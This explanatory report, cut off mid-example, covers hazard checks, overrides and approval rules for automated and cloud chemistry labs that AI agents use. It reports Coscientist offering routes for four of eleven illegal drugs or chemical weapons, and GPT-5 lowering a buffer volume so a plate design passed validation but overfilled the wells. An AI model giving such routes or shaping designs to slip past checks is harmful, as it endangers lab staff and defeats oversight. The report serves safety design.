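The published errors for a similar check, on measuring volumes, all concern whether the protocol can be executed. Emerald Cloud Lab (2020) lists a sample too small for a density measurement, a container that the chosen method can't measure, and a container that can't be moved. Another error involves chemistry, but only because some liquids give off vapors that disturb the ultrasonic sensor.

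The check with the most promising name is described in Emerald Cloud Lab's *CompatibleMaterialsQ*. It compares the materials that a sample would damage with the materials inside an instrument that the sample would touch. The sample passes if the two lists have nothing in common:

IncompatibleMaterials(sample) ∩ WettedMaterials(instrument) = ∅

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear in both lists, and ∅ means none. The damage ratings come from a table by the equipment supplier Cole-Parmer, and only its worst rating, "severe effect," counts as incompatible.

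The function checks whether samples would damage the instrument. It accepts several samples at once but doesn't check them against each other. Given bleach and hydrochloric acid, it tests each against the instrument's plastic tubing and seals, and returns True if the plastic can withstand both.

The function also assumes that a chemical is compatible with everything if the database has no compatibility information for it. Users of Emerald's database can enter "None" for a chemical they know damages nothing, while an empty entry may only mean that nobody has checked, but the function passes both. New compounds are the most likely to have empty entries, so the check is weakest for the chemicals on which a self-driving laboratory would need it most.

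### Hazard labels

Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadMolecule* describes the hazard data kept for each substance. The record can state that the substance is a strong acid, a strong base or flammable, that it ignites in air, or that it reacts violently with water. It can also require a ventilated enclosure. If the software detects that a chemical is hazardous, someone must supply a safety data sheet. One field bans a substance from the laboratory because the facility isn't yet equipped to handle it. This ban is the clearest case in Emerald's public documentation of the laboratory refusing a chemical, and it applies to individual substances.

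The accuracy of the labels depends on the people who enter them. One example in the documentation gives formaldehyde a flammability rating of 0 and labels it radioactive, although formaldehyde is flammable and not radioactive. The values are presumably placeholders to illustrate the format, but they show that a correctly formatted entry can still be wrong.

When samples are mixed, Emerald Cloud Lab's software tries to work out the mixture's labels. According to Emerald's *DefineEHSInformation*, it often carries over the ingredients' safety restrictions, much as BioScript carries over reactive groups. Customers who think the result is too strict can overrule it at any time, which makes sense if, for example, bisulfite has destroyed all the bleach in a flask. But the customer may be far from the technician who relies on the label, and Emerald warns that accurate information is crucial for operators'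 safety.

Emerald Cloud Lab's software uses these labels in at least one check, *ValidStorageConditionQ*, which tests whether a sample's safety information matches the place where it will be stored. The published functions don't include a rule against mixing acids with oxidizers, though Emerald may have one internally. Such a rule would be a fairly small addition, since the database already has labels for both.

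### Orders from AI agents

ChemCrow, an agent that researchers at EPFL and the University of Rochester built on GPT-4 in 2023, used the robotic platform RoboRXN to make the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts. RoboRXN rejects some procedures, typically for errors such as too little solvent or an invalid purification step, which a person would normally fix. ChemCrow used the error messages to revise its procedures until the platform accepted them, a repair loop like those used with protocol compilers.

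ChemCrow's safety tools were part of the agent, separate from RoboRXN's validation. One tool runs automatically before the agent plans a synthesis, and stops the agent if the molecule is on a list of chemical weapons and their precursors. Another looks up whether a substance is classed as explosive, and a third summarizes its hazards. Each tool checks one substance at a time. Bleach and hydrochloric acid should pass the first two checks, since neither is a chemical weapon or an explosive. The hazard summary might mention that they react with each other, but the language model would still have to change the plan in response.

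Coscientist, the GPT-4 agent that wrote and debugged robot code during its experiments, also placed an order with Emerald. It searched the documentation for suitable functions and wrote SLL code to analyze a caffeine standard by liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture. Emerald's software filled in settings such as the column and solvents, and the laboratory ran the code. This order shows that an agent can write valid code for a cloud laboratory, but it did not test how the laboratory handles a dangerous synthesis, because Coscientist's chemical reactions took place on a local liquid-handling robot.

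Coscientist's developers asked an early version for syntheses of 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a route for four and refused the other seven, five of them only after a web search. Those refusals came from the language model and what it found online, so they are not evidence about Emerald's screening.

The best-documented AI orders come from a much larger biology project by OpenAI and Ginkgo. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six months, Ginkgo's laboratory ran 480 of GPT-5's plate designs, which contained 29,527 different mixtures of 20 µL each. The best mixture cut the protein's cost by 40% compared with the previous record.

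Every design had to pass a schema, a formal description of what a valid order looks like, written with the Python library Pydantic. The schema had three parts:

- The plate model covered the layout and the number and position of controls.
- The sample model covered each mixture and how many copies of it the plate needed.
- The reagent model checked each reagent against the laboratory's stock and the volumes allowed.

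The team generated twice as many designs as it needed, because some would fail.

The constraints that Smith and colleagues list for the schema concern form, experimental design and equipment. None tests for a dangerous reaction, although they describe the schema as a filter for scientific validity. Omitting such a test was probably sensible for tiny, water-based mixtures of salts, sugars and cell extract. GPT-5 could choose only from a fixed list of ingredients, and when it suggested new reagents, the team decided which to buy and add. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the equipment.

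Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws, and both designs had passed validation. In one, GPT-5 lowered the stated volume of a buffer that every well had to contain, which left room in the design for other reagents. The actual wells ended up with more than 20 µL, presumably because the robot still dispensed the full amount of buffer. The team then changed the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanoliters to microliters by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Each well received only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed.

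Both mistakes were harmless here, but a wrong volume or a missing ingredient could be much more serious in a reaction that gives off heat. The count of two flaws in 480 also includes only those that somebody noticed afterward, so plates with less obvious mistakes could have been missed.

The three cases compare as follows:

| Type of check | ChemCrow at RoboRXN | Coscientist at Emerald | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
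|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Rejected invalid steps | Required valid SLL code | Pydantic schema |
| Equipment | Rejected too little solvent | Chose instrument settings | Layout, volumes and stock |
| Controlled substances | The agent's own tools | The model's own refusals, in a separate test | None described, but people chose the reagent list |
| Accidental reaction | A general hazard summary from the agent | None described | None described |

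### What the customer and the operator can't see

A chemist at the bench can notice a flask getting warm or a greenish gas above the liquid, but a remote customer may learn of a problem only from the data. For example, when an instrument ran Coscientist's order, it injected an air bubble along with the caffeine, and signs of the bubble appeared in the results.

Scheduling can change an experiment too. Ginkgo's mixtures were supposed to stay at 30 °C for 20 hours, but when the laboratory was busy, some stayed for up to 30. The team later gave GPT-5 the actual times so it could account for them. The extra time made little difference to safety here, but it could matter a great deal for an unstable compound. A hazard check should therefore cover the longest wait the schedule allows, or the software should repeat the check when the schedule changes.

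The operator may not know what a customer has sent. At Emerald, customers must describe their samples truthfully and choose the right database entry, or "Model," for each one. If a potentially hazardous substance has no entry, Emerald must certify the customer's proposed entry before it accepts the sample. Certification doesn't catch a customer who picks the wrong existing entry. Suppose someone sends bleach but chooses the entry for dilute sodium hydroxide. Both liquids are basic, so adding acid would look like an ordinary neutralization and would pass a check against even a perfect table of reactive groups.

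Other laboratories avoid much of this problem by limiting the materials they accept. The user agreement of BIOFAB, a shared biology facility, allows only non-pathogenic DNA and laboratory strains of one bacterium and one yeast. Ginkgo's Cloud Lab doesn't accept outside biological samples or send materials back, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. Customers send instructions and receive data, so the laboratory can use reagents it has bought and labeled itself. A similar rule would seriously restrict chemical synthesis, since many chemists want to start from a compound that only they have.

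Operators often don't know the purpose of an experiment either, partly because customers want secrecy. Emerald keeps customers' work private by default but has the right to inspect it. Chemspeed's *IBM Expands AI-Driven Materials Discovery Capabilities, Signs New Industry Collaborations* (2022) stresses that RoboRXN has to be secure for organizations with proprietary data.

Preventing deliberate misuse requires a different check, one that considers the purpose of the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA tests instrument code in a simulation, which could catch an attempt to measure a sample before loading it. Turner argues that screening for biological misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work. Checking for accidental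 reactions requires another assessment, because a misuse screen would pass the bleach oxidation, which has an innocent purpose. A check for accidents might in turn pass a carefully run synthesis of a chemical weapon.

Sharing equipment creates hazards that no single customer can detect, because customers can't see each other's protocols. One who rinses bleach into a waste line can't know that another will rinse acid into it. Emerald's database can mark a chemical as safe to pour down a standard drain, but that label applies to each chemical on its own. Only the operator has the records to check combinations. It could do this with a method like ChemStor's, which assigns incompatible chemicals to separate containers.

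### Who is responsible

Emerald's agreement gives most of the responsibility to the customer. Customers must make sure that their experiments don't endanger Emerald's staff, and they warrant that the experiments are not "objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art." Emerald provides no scientific advice. It may seek compensation for harm caused by a breach of these promises, and it limits its own liability, as far as the law allows, to what the customer paid for the experiment.

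Some of these promises are hard for a customer to keep. Under the agreement, the products of an experiment are the customer's samples, and samples must not be "highly volatile, or otherwise dangerous." Customers can look up the product of a known synthesis, but those searching for new compounds may have to make this promise before anyone knows whether it is true.

The customer must also cover third-party claims about the customer's samples, including claims about using them "in combination with other Samples." The agreement defines a sample broadly enough that "other Samples" could include another customer's material in a shared waste line. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but as written, a customer could be liable for a mixture that only Emerald could have foreseen.

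For restricted chemicals, the customer also has to obtain the permits and send Emerald the paperwork. The agreement applies Texas rules on controlled substances but gives the physical laboratory's location as California. A customer would be wise to ask which state's rules apply before sending anything.

If Emerald decides that a sample is a safety risk, it can destroy or return the sample as soon as it has notified the customer. It can also suspend an account, which keeps waiting experiments from starting. Emerald can choose to let experiments that are already running finish, which is sensible when a reaction is half-finished.

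The agreement restricts AI agents more than Emerald's technology requires. It allows only humans to use the laboratory, through Emerald's own interfaces, and forbids robots and scripts from making systematic queries without prior written permission. The account holder is responsible for everything that happens under the account, with or without their knowledge, so a research group that gave an agent its login would be responsible for the agent's orders even if no person had read them.

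## When software should refuse and when it should warn

When a check finds a possible hazard, RABIT stops the whole experiment, but many programs only show a message. The table lists the main ways software can respond when a robot is about to add acid to leftover bleach.

| Response | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Record it | The software logs the hazard, and the robot adds the acid |
| Warn | The software shows a message, and the robot adds the acid |
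| Require acknowledgment | The robot waits until the user confirms that they have seen the message |
| Hold for review | The robot waits until someone else, such as a safety officer, makes a decision |
| Refuse | The robot doesn't add the acid, and the user can't dismiss the refusal |

A warning works only if somebody reads it in time to act. A chemist who sees one while planning an experiment can still change the plan. If the same warning appears during an unattended overnight run, the robot continues and the warning serves only as a record.

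Hospitals have similar options for risky prescriptions, but they don't use the terms consistently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a "hard stop" prevents an order from going ahead, sometimes until the doctor has consulted an expert such as a pharmacist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, it is an alert that the prescriber must respond to before continuing, possibly just by acknowledging it. A laboratory buying software with "hard stops" should ask whether they block a protocol or only require a response.

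### How laboratory software responds

*AI4Green* describes an open-source electronic notebook that color-codes hazards while chemists plan their reactions, which is one of the mildest responses software can give. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that, in one demonstration, predicted that a reaction would make 4-chlorophenol and warned that this product is toxic and needs careful handling.

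ChemCrow stops automatically only for chemical weapons and their precursors. For a compound rated as explosive, *ChemCrow* (2023) describes "an appropriate warning or error."

*LabGuard* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which each rule has its own severity and response. The software can log a violation, or it can modify or block the robot's action. The paper's example rule has a high severity and blocks any pouring, transfer or mixing that would combine hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the two chemicals in the bleach protocol.

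### Alerts in electronic notebooks

Drug companies have used hazard alerts for longer than most automated laboratories have. In CAS's *Safety in numbers*, a chemist recalls a fire that started when someone mixed trifluoroacetic acid with powdered sodium borohydride. The department discussed the fire at a safety briefing, but the same accident happened again four years later. The chemist then helped set up a system that shows a warning in the electronic notebook just before the synthesis and can also e-mail the safety department. The system reportedly eliminated repeat incidents, but the account gives no numbers.

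That system inspired the Chemical Safety Library, a free collection of hazardous reactions. The Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit for life sciences research, created it, and CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, now owns it. The Pistoia Alliance explained at the launch that companies can load the data into their own notebooks or inventory systems. At Bristol Myers Squibb, the notebook shows a warning when a scientist enters a combination of reagents listed in the library. Manfredi, who led the project there, considers the warning most useful for pairs of reagents that seem harmless separately.

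The Chemical Safety Library had 138 records by 2020 and more than 500 by 2024, according to CAS. It is small partly because its entry requirement is strict. According to DCHAS's *Pistoia Alliance Chemical Safety Library (CSL)* (2023), two substances must have been involved in a hazardous or potentially hazardous reaction, and incompatibility alone isn't enough. A match therefore deserves attention, but finding no match is very weak evidence that a mixture is safe.

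*Reactive Chemical Hazard Alerting in Pharmaceutical Electronic Lab Notebooks* (May and Sayle, 2015) describes Casandra, a server that checks reactions as chemists enter them. Casandra returns a report, and the notebook software may then ask the user to confirm compliance. The same rule could produce a brief note at one company and a required acknowledgment at another.

In a larger test, described in *Encoding Reactive Chemical Hazards and Incompatibilities in an Alerting System*, May and Sayle (2015) wrote 1,375 rules based on CAMEO's reactive groups and ran them on 1,566,049 reactions from US patents. The rules flagged 91% of the reactions, most of which chemists had presumably carried out without an accident. For one reaction, an alert stated that metal hydrides can reduce esters to alcohols, which was probably the chemist's aim. A second alert described an explosion involving tetravinyllead,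 because the pattern for organometallic compounds matched anything containing a metal.

May and Sayle call this "information overload" and point out that CAMEO was designed for emergency responders. Responders need to know about everything that could react, but a chemist usually wants the reagents to react.

No company appears to have published how many notebook alerts its chemists saw, heeded or dismissed. Some of these figures probably exist, because *Pharmaceutical industry best practices in lessons learned* (Sayle and Mayfield, 2017) describes a server log of which chemists have seen which alerts.

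Hospitals do publish such figures for drug-interaction warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Many of those overrides may have been justified. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven warranted action before the patient's next regular visit. Chemists may respond differently, but these are the closest figures available.

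### When blocking costs less than warning

Suppose the software flags a step that is hazardous with probability p. A needless block costs c, and a missed hazard costs L on average. Blocking the step wastes c only if the step was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Letting the step run has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (c + L)

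As an example, assume that a laboratory runs 10,000 steps, of which 20 are hazardous. The check catches 95% of the hazardous steps and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. That makes 19 true flags and about 200 false ones, so the probability that a flagged step is hazardous is

p = 19 / (19 + 200) ≈ 8.7%

If a needless block costs $100 and a missed hazard costs $50,000, blocking a step costs less on average when its probability of being hazardous is above 100 / 50,100, or about 0.2%. A flagged step's probability is more than 40 times that threshold, so it should be blocked even though more than nine in ten flags are false.

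Now suppose the software only warns, and users heed one warning in ten, whether it is true or false.

| Policy | Hazardous steps that run | Safe steps stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Warn, with one in ten heeded | 18.1 | 20 | $907,000 |
| Block | 1 | 200 | $70,000 |

The warnings prevent about two of the 20 hazards. They would prevent more if users could tell which warnings were true. But for warnings to work as well as blocks, users would have to heed about 98% of the true ones, even if they dismissed every false one without any loss.

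The result depends on the cost of a needless block. A hundred dollars might cover an hour of delay, but not a ruined week-long experiment. If the other figures stay the same, blocking is no longer worthwhile when a needless block costs more than about $4,760. The cost of a missed hazard is even harder to estimate, particularly if somebody could get hurt, and a laboratory may reasonably decide that saving time never justifies that risk.

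### Why frequent blocks can backfire

The calculation treats each block separately, but a chemist has to get a whole protocol through. If a protocol has 50 safe steps and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through without a block is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Nearly two-thirds of safe protocols would therefore stop at least once. Some chemists would start looking for ways around the checker, such as running the reaction by hand or entering bleach as "oxidant solution A" so that the lookup finds nothing. If chemists moved 2% of the hazardous steps outside the checker, the extra missed hazards would cost about $19,000, nearly as much as all the false alarms.

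Liu and colleagues report a harmless change made outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving a campaign of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which required raising the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new limit directly into its record. The change only allowed more measurements, but the same kind of edit could have removed a safety limit.

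Frequent warnings can be harmful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing false alarms and then miss real ones. Strict blocks have also harmed patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a near "hard stop" that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

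RABIT raised no false alarms in its tests, but it mostly checks facts such as whether a door is open. Whether two chemicals are dangerous together depends on many more factors, so a chemical checker will probably always raise some false alarms.

### Sorting alerts and narrowing the rules

Software can block fewer protocols by reserving blocks for serious hazards. Under the cost rule, if the worst likely outcome is a spoiled sample worth $500, the threshold for blocking rises to 100 / 600, or about 17%. A flag that is right 8.7% of the time then justifies only a warning.

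Sorting may also make people take the remaining alerts more seriously. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarizes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% of them at the other. Other differences between the two hospitals could explain part of the gap, and the 100% rate suggests that the software may not have let clinicians refuse.

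Standard hazard symbols are too coarse for deciding whether software should refuse or warn. Sayle and Mayfield point out that methanol, a common solvent, has the same warning symbols as dimethylmercury, which is far more dangerous. The system they describe, which implements Merck's published safety rules at another drug company, therefore alerts chemists by default only to hazards in the most severe category.

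It also limits how often an alert repeats. For example, an alert about an environmentally harmful solvent may appear at most once a month. That makes sense for a policy reminder, but it would be a poor rule for mixing bleach and acid, which is equally dangerous every time.

Merck's rules also depend on scale. Any reaction in a vessel larger than 5 L counts as large-scale, partly because large volumes lose heat less efficiently. But Merck recognized the need to review much smaller reactions too after a senior scientist seriously injured a hand while isolating less than 5 g of a diazonium salt, a type of compound that can explode.

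Narrower rules also reduce false alarms. In May and Sayle's patent test, 91% of reactions triggered some alert, but only 41% matched a specific incompatibility, such as acetonitrile with halogens. A system that blocked 41% of reactions would still be blocking far too many.

Narrower rules may also miss more hazards. Under the assumptions above, one missed hazard is as bad as 500 needless blocks. The example has only 200 false alarms, so even removing all of them wouldn't justify missing one more hazard, unless it also kept people from bypassing the checker. It is usually better to add information that separates safe cases from dangerous ones, such as how much bisulfite is already in the flask.

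### When the data are missing

Sometimes a check can't determine whether a protocol is safe because it has no information about one of the chemicals. Such gaps are common, and not only for new compounds. Sayle and Mayfield found safety information for only 11,487 (about 0.01%) of the 91 million compounds then in PubChem, a public chemical database.

Treating missing data as a pass, as Emerald's materials check does, is the easiest option to program. In a check based on reactive groups, this makes an unlisted reagent look safer than water, because a reagent with no assigned groups can't form a forbidden pair with anything.

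Under the cost rule, the software should block steps with unlisted reagents if they are even slightly more likely than average to be hazardous. In the example, 20 of 10,000 steps are hazardous, so a step about which the software knows nothing has a 0.2% chance of being hazardous, which is almost exactly the threshold for blocking.

But a laboratory that makes new compounds can't refuse every unlisted one, or it would run very few protocols. Holding the protocol for review is a better default. A chemist can assign the reagent to reactive groups once, and the software can reuse that decision. Software can also estimate hazards from a compound's structure. Sayle and Mayfield suggest looking for chemical groups associated with explosives, such as azides and peroxides, and calculating how much heat the compound would release if it decomposed.

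The right response also depends on why the data are missing. If the database didn't respond, the software can retry and hold the protocol if it still gets no response. If the name is misspelled, a program such as Casandra can correct it, but the user should confirm the correction because a single letter separates sodium chloride, which is table salt, from sodium chlorite, a strong oxidizer.

A safety rule can also go unchecked. If LabGuard's language model can't turn a written rule into a valid check, the software rejects or flags the result, and no check runs for that rule. A laboratory should treat this as a failure and fix it before the robot starts. *LabGuard* reports that the system caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios in a simulated test. With correctly translated rules, it caught 54. The other 16 needed kinds of checks that the system didn't have, such as tracking reactions that release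 heat, so blocking instead of warning would not have caught them.

### Refusing partway through a run

If the software refuses a protocol before the first step, no reagents are mixed. Once the run has started, a refusal stops the robot, but any reaction already under way continues.

This changes the cost calculation. Suppose that stopping adds an expected cost h, from whatever the mixture might do while it waits. The software should then stop only when

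p > (c + h) / (c + L)

If h is $5,000, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2% to about 10%. A flag with an 8.7% chance of being right would justify refusing to start the protocol, but not stopping it halfway. It is much better to find the problem early, or to prepare a way to stop that keeps h small.

The bleach protocol is fairly easy to pause just before the robot adds the acid, because the mixture is at room temperature and the robot can keep stirring it while someone fetches the bisulfite. A protocol that uses sodium hydride in the solvent dimethylformamide (DMF) is much harder to pause. May and Sayle use this pair as an example of a self-accelerating reaction, in which the heat released speeds up the reaction. If the software refuses a later step and turns off the cooling, it could cause an accident. Stirring may also need to continue, because unmixed reagents can build up and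 then react all at once when stirring resumes.

Sometimes the safest option is to quench the mixture, which means adding something that destroys the reactive chemical. Chemists often quench leftover hydride by slowly adding an alcohol. But hydrides react with alcohols to release flammable hydrogen gas, and Casandra has a rule that flags the combination. A checker that blocked every such pair would refuse the step that makes the flask safe. To avoid this, the laboratory should review the quench along with the original protocol, including how fast to add the alcohol and where the hydrogen will go.

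An emergency stop can also block the commands needed to bring a reaction under control. The one that Liu and colleagues built refuses all further submissions until a person releases it, although nobody used it during their campaign. That is fine for an instrument that only measures samples, but in a synthesis it would also block the quench. The software therefore needs to keep a few actions available during a stop, such as cooling, stirring and adding the quench.

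A protocol could also mark the points where the mixture can safely wait, and for how long. Before the run continued past one of these points, the software would check every step up to the next point and reserve the equipment and waste bottles those steps need. If a check failed, the run would stop there. With sodium hydride, for example, the last safe point might be just before the hydride is added to the DMF, so the software would have to confirm by then that the cooling works, the next reagent is available and the quench is ready.

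## Who may override a check or approve a run

A check that uses reactive groups rejects the bleach oxidation even when the protocol includes bisulfite. To run that protocol, someone has to override the check by recording a decision to go ahead despite the failed check. A laboratory may also require sign-off, which means a named, authorized person must approve a protocol or campaign before it runs, even if it passed every check.

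### What an override should record

The table shows what a record for this case might contain, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed rule | Acid must not enter a vessel that contains an oxidizer (step 9, flask 1) |
| Protocol version | Version 4, with a fingerprint of the compiled file |
| Reason | Step 7 adds enough bisulfite to destroy all the leftover bleach |
| Added precautions | A test strip must show no oxidant before step 9, and the flask stays in a fume hood |
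| Approver | Name, role and time of approval |
| Expiry | After one run or 14 days, whichever comes first |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits a single character. Without it, an override for "the bleach oxidation" would also cover a later version that left out the bisulfite. The override should also name the failed rule and lift only that rule, so that the software still stops the run if, say, the flask would overflow.

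The precautions should be steps in the protocol wherever possible. If the test strip check appears only in a comment, the robot will add the acid whatever the result. Adding the step changes the file, so the approver should sign the version that includes it.

An expiry date is useful because the reason for an override can stop being true. If someone replaces a bottle of 5% bleach with 12.5% bleach, the same volume needs about two and a half times as much bisulfite.

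US plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must already cover most of these points. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the federal rule for those plants, requires written procedures for "management of change." Before changing a process, the employer must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will be needed, and who must authorize it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind," meaning one that meets the original design specification, such as an identical pump. Replacing 5% bleach with 12.5% bleach would not be exempt.

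The same rule requires a permit for welding and similar work near a covered process. The permit must identify the object to be worked on, state the authorized dates, and document that the fire precautions are already in place. An override that covers one protocol version for 14 days has similar limits.

### Who can give permission

The weakest form of permission is an acknowledgment by the person who submitted the protocol. It shows that they saw the message but adds no new judgment, since they also wrote the protocol. That is enough for a reminder about a smelly solvent. Software should record it as an acknowledgment, not an approval, because someone reading the log later could easily mistake it for a review.

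A second chemist can find mistakes in the author's reasoning. Suppose 10 millimoles of bleach remain in the flask and the author adds 40 millimoles of bisulfite to be safe. This removes the bleach, but acid reacts with the 30 millimoles of leftover bisulfite and could release up to about 0.7 liters of sulfur dioxide, which is also toxic. A colleague may be more likely to notice this because the author was thinking about chlorine, and could suggest a smaller excess of bisulfite and slower addition of the acid. However, a colleague from the same group may share the author's habits, or may approve the run in the hope of getting the same favor later.

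A safety officer usually knows more about the building than about any particular reaction. They can judge whether the ventilation could handle a release, and they know what else is running nearby and whether two groups share a waste line, but they may not know that acid and bisulfite make sulfur dioxide. An unusual reaction at a large scale may therefore need approval from both a chemist and a safety officer.

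Finally, some rules should have no override. A hard block stops only the person or agent submitting the protocol, so someone else may still be able to lift it. A rule with no override needs stronger evidence, because nobody can let through the safe cases it wrongly stops. The reactive-group rule would be a poor choice for that reason. A better choice would be a rule that acid may not enter the flask while the test strip shows leftover oxidant. If that rule turns out to be wrong, the laboratory can change it through a slower review, when no reaction is waiting.

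### What the law requires

The main US rule for research laboratories, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires a written Chemical Hygiene Plan (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The plan must state when an operation needs prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. Lab Manager gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. The rule itself doesn't list these operations, so laboratories could differ on whether to require approval for acidifying anything that has contained bleach.

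OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* applies to laboratory-scale work, which it defines as work in containers that one person can easily and safely handle. The work must also involve several chemicals or procedures, with protective equipment in common use, and it must not be part of a production process or simulate one. Work by a robot using a 250 mL flask would normally be covered. A self-driving laboratory that tests conditions for a factory might not be covered if its runs simulate production. Other OSHA standards would then apply.

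The rule also exempts uses with no potential for employee exposure, such as ready-made pregnancy tests. The operator of an automated laboratory would struggle to claim this exemption while its staff load bottles, empty waste and clear jams.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plan to protect employees from health hazards, such as toxicity and corrosion, but not from physical hazards, such as explosives and oxidizers, which it defines separately. Employees must be trained on both. A laboratory whose approval list covers only toxic exposure could comply with much of the text and still omit a reaction whose main danger is fire.

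The people at risk in a cloud laboratory work for its operator, so the duty to define prior approval presumably falls on the operator. A customer who confirms an order at Emerald has not given the employer's approval unless Emerald has designated customers to give it, which would be odd.

The process-safety rule covers much larger operations. According to eCFR, it applies to processes with at least a specified quantity of certain listed chemicals and, with some exceptions, to those with 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) of flammable gas or liquid in one location. Few research laboratories will reach that second threshold, which equals more than 5,000 liters of acetone.

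Small laboratories can still borrow from the rule. It requires information about what would happen if materials accidentally mixed in a foreseeable way, which would include bleach and acid in a shared waste bottle. It also requires a team to analyze the hazards, including someone with experience of that specific process and someone who knows the method of analysis. These are good criteria for choosing approvers in an automated laboratory, where a robotics engineer may know how the robot adds acid to a flask but not how the acid will react.

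European rules emphasize risk assessment more than who signs. The UK's Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations require employers to assess the risk before work that could expose employees to a hazardous substance, and to review the assessment after a significant change in the work. The EU's Chemical Agents Directive allows new work with hazardous chemicals to begin only after the employer has assessed the risk and put the necessary precautions in place. As in the United States, separate rules cover sites with very large quantities of hazardous chemicals. None of these rules makes a second chemist's signature a general requirement, so a laboratory in Europe also has to design its own levels of approval.

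### How universities review experiments

Stony Brook University's *Hazard Reviews & Safety Protocols* describes a system with three levels:

- A Clearance Check covers low-hazard work and familiar medium-hazard work. Each laboratory designates a trained person to do it.
- A Local Peer Review covers projects that could affect everyone in the laboratory. The reviewer is at least the laboratory supervisor, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the group) or the university's Chemical Hygiene Officer.
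- Prior Protocol Approval covers high-hazard procedures that need extra protection. The principal investigator must review them.

The highest level, as written, doesn't require anyone from outside the research group, although the middle level at least allows for the Chemical Hygiene Officer. The principal investigator probably knows the chemistry best but also has the most interest in getting the result. An automated laboratory that copies this system should add an outside reviewer at the highest level.

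The university says the laboratory director should review a procedure for new approval if someone changes, replaces or deletes an ingredient, or changes the quantity of chemicals by 25% or more. Equipment failures, unexpected results and suspected exposures also call for a review. Deleting the bisulfite would therefore require a review, and software could detect the deletion by comparing two versions of the protocol.

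When applying the 25% rule, software should compare each new version with the last one that a person approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one, four increases of 24% can raise a quantity to about 2.4 times the original (1.24⁴) without any of them reaching the threshold.

Under the University of Waterloo's *Health and Safety* program for chemical engineering, researchers write a report for each project, which identifies and evaluates the hazards and sets out controls. A separate method for developing operating procedures covers projects with unusual risks.

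Both universities' methods resemble the guidance of the American Chemical Society (ACS), which offers researchers several ways to evaluate hazards, including checklists and "what if" questions. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) reports that the ACS formed a safety committee in 1963, partly because chemists kept getting hurt in accidents that existing knowledge could have prevented.

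The "what if" method is particularly useful for robots. In Stony Brook University's version, experienced people ask about equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as power cuts. For the bleach protocol, someone might ask what happens if the bisulfite pump jams. A chemist at the bench would notice that no liquid was coming out, but a robot without a flow sensor would go on to add the acid. A static check would pass the protocol because its text is correct, so the protocol needs the test strip to catch this kind of failure.

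### Approving runs, protocols or campaigns

A laboratory also has to decide how much work one approval covers.

| What a person approves | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | The reviewer can consider the current bottles, waste and schedule | It takes the most time, and reviewers may start approving by habit |
| A protocol, once | One careful review covers many runs | The laboratory may change after the approval |
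| Limits for a campaign | Software can choose experiments when nobody is present | The reviewer has to judge combinations that nobody has listed |

If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, approving every run would require nearly 17 hours of chemists' time daily. Approving a protocol once avoids most of that work and suits a synthesis that the robot will repeat without changes. But a one-time approval can't account for later changes in the laboratory, such as a waste bottle that another run filled with acid yesterday, so the software still needs a command-time check before each addition.

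Approved limits cover the reagents, amounts, conditions and number of runs. In the Toronto campaign by Liu and colleagues, one approval covered many measurements, and the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. If each measurement had needed approval, someone would have had to stay awake or the instrument would have sat idle.

Stony Brook University applies a similar idea to human researchers. It tells them to define "safe operating parameters," including concentration, flow rate, pressure, quantity, temperature and volume, and lets them vary the experiment within those limits without a new hazard review. Its guidance also suggests matching the equipment to the scale. A sensor failure is a problem even on a 10 mL vessel, but a 10 L reactor should not depend on a single sensor.

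Separate limits can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kJ per mole of added reagent, and the chemist has in mind a typical run that adds 0.1 moles over 30 minutes. The average heat output is

0.1 × 100,000 / 1,800 ≈ 5.6 watts

Now suppose the approved limits allow up to 0.2 moles and as little as 5 minutes. Each limit looks reasonable, but an optimizer may choose both extremes at once:

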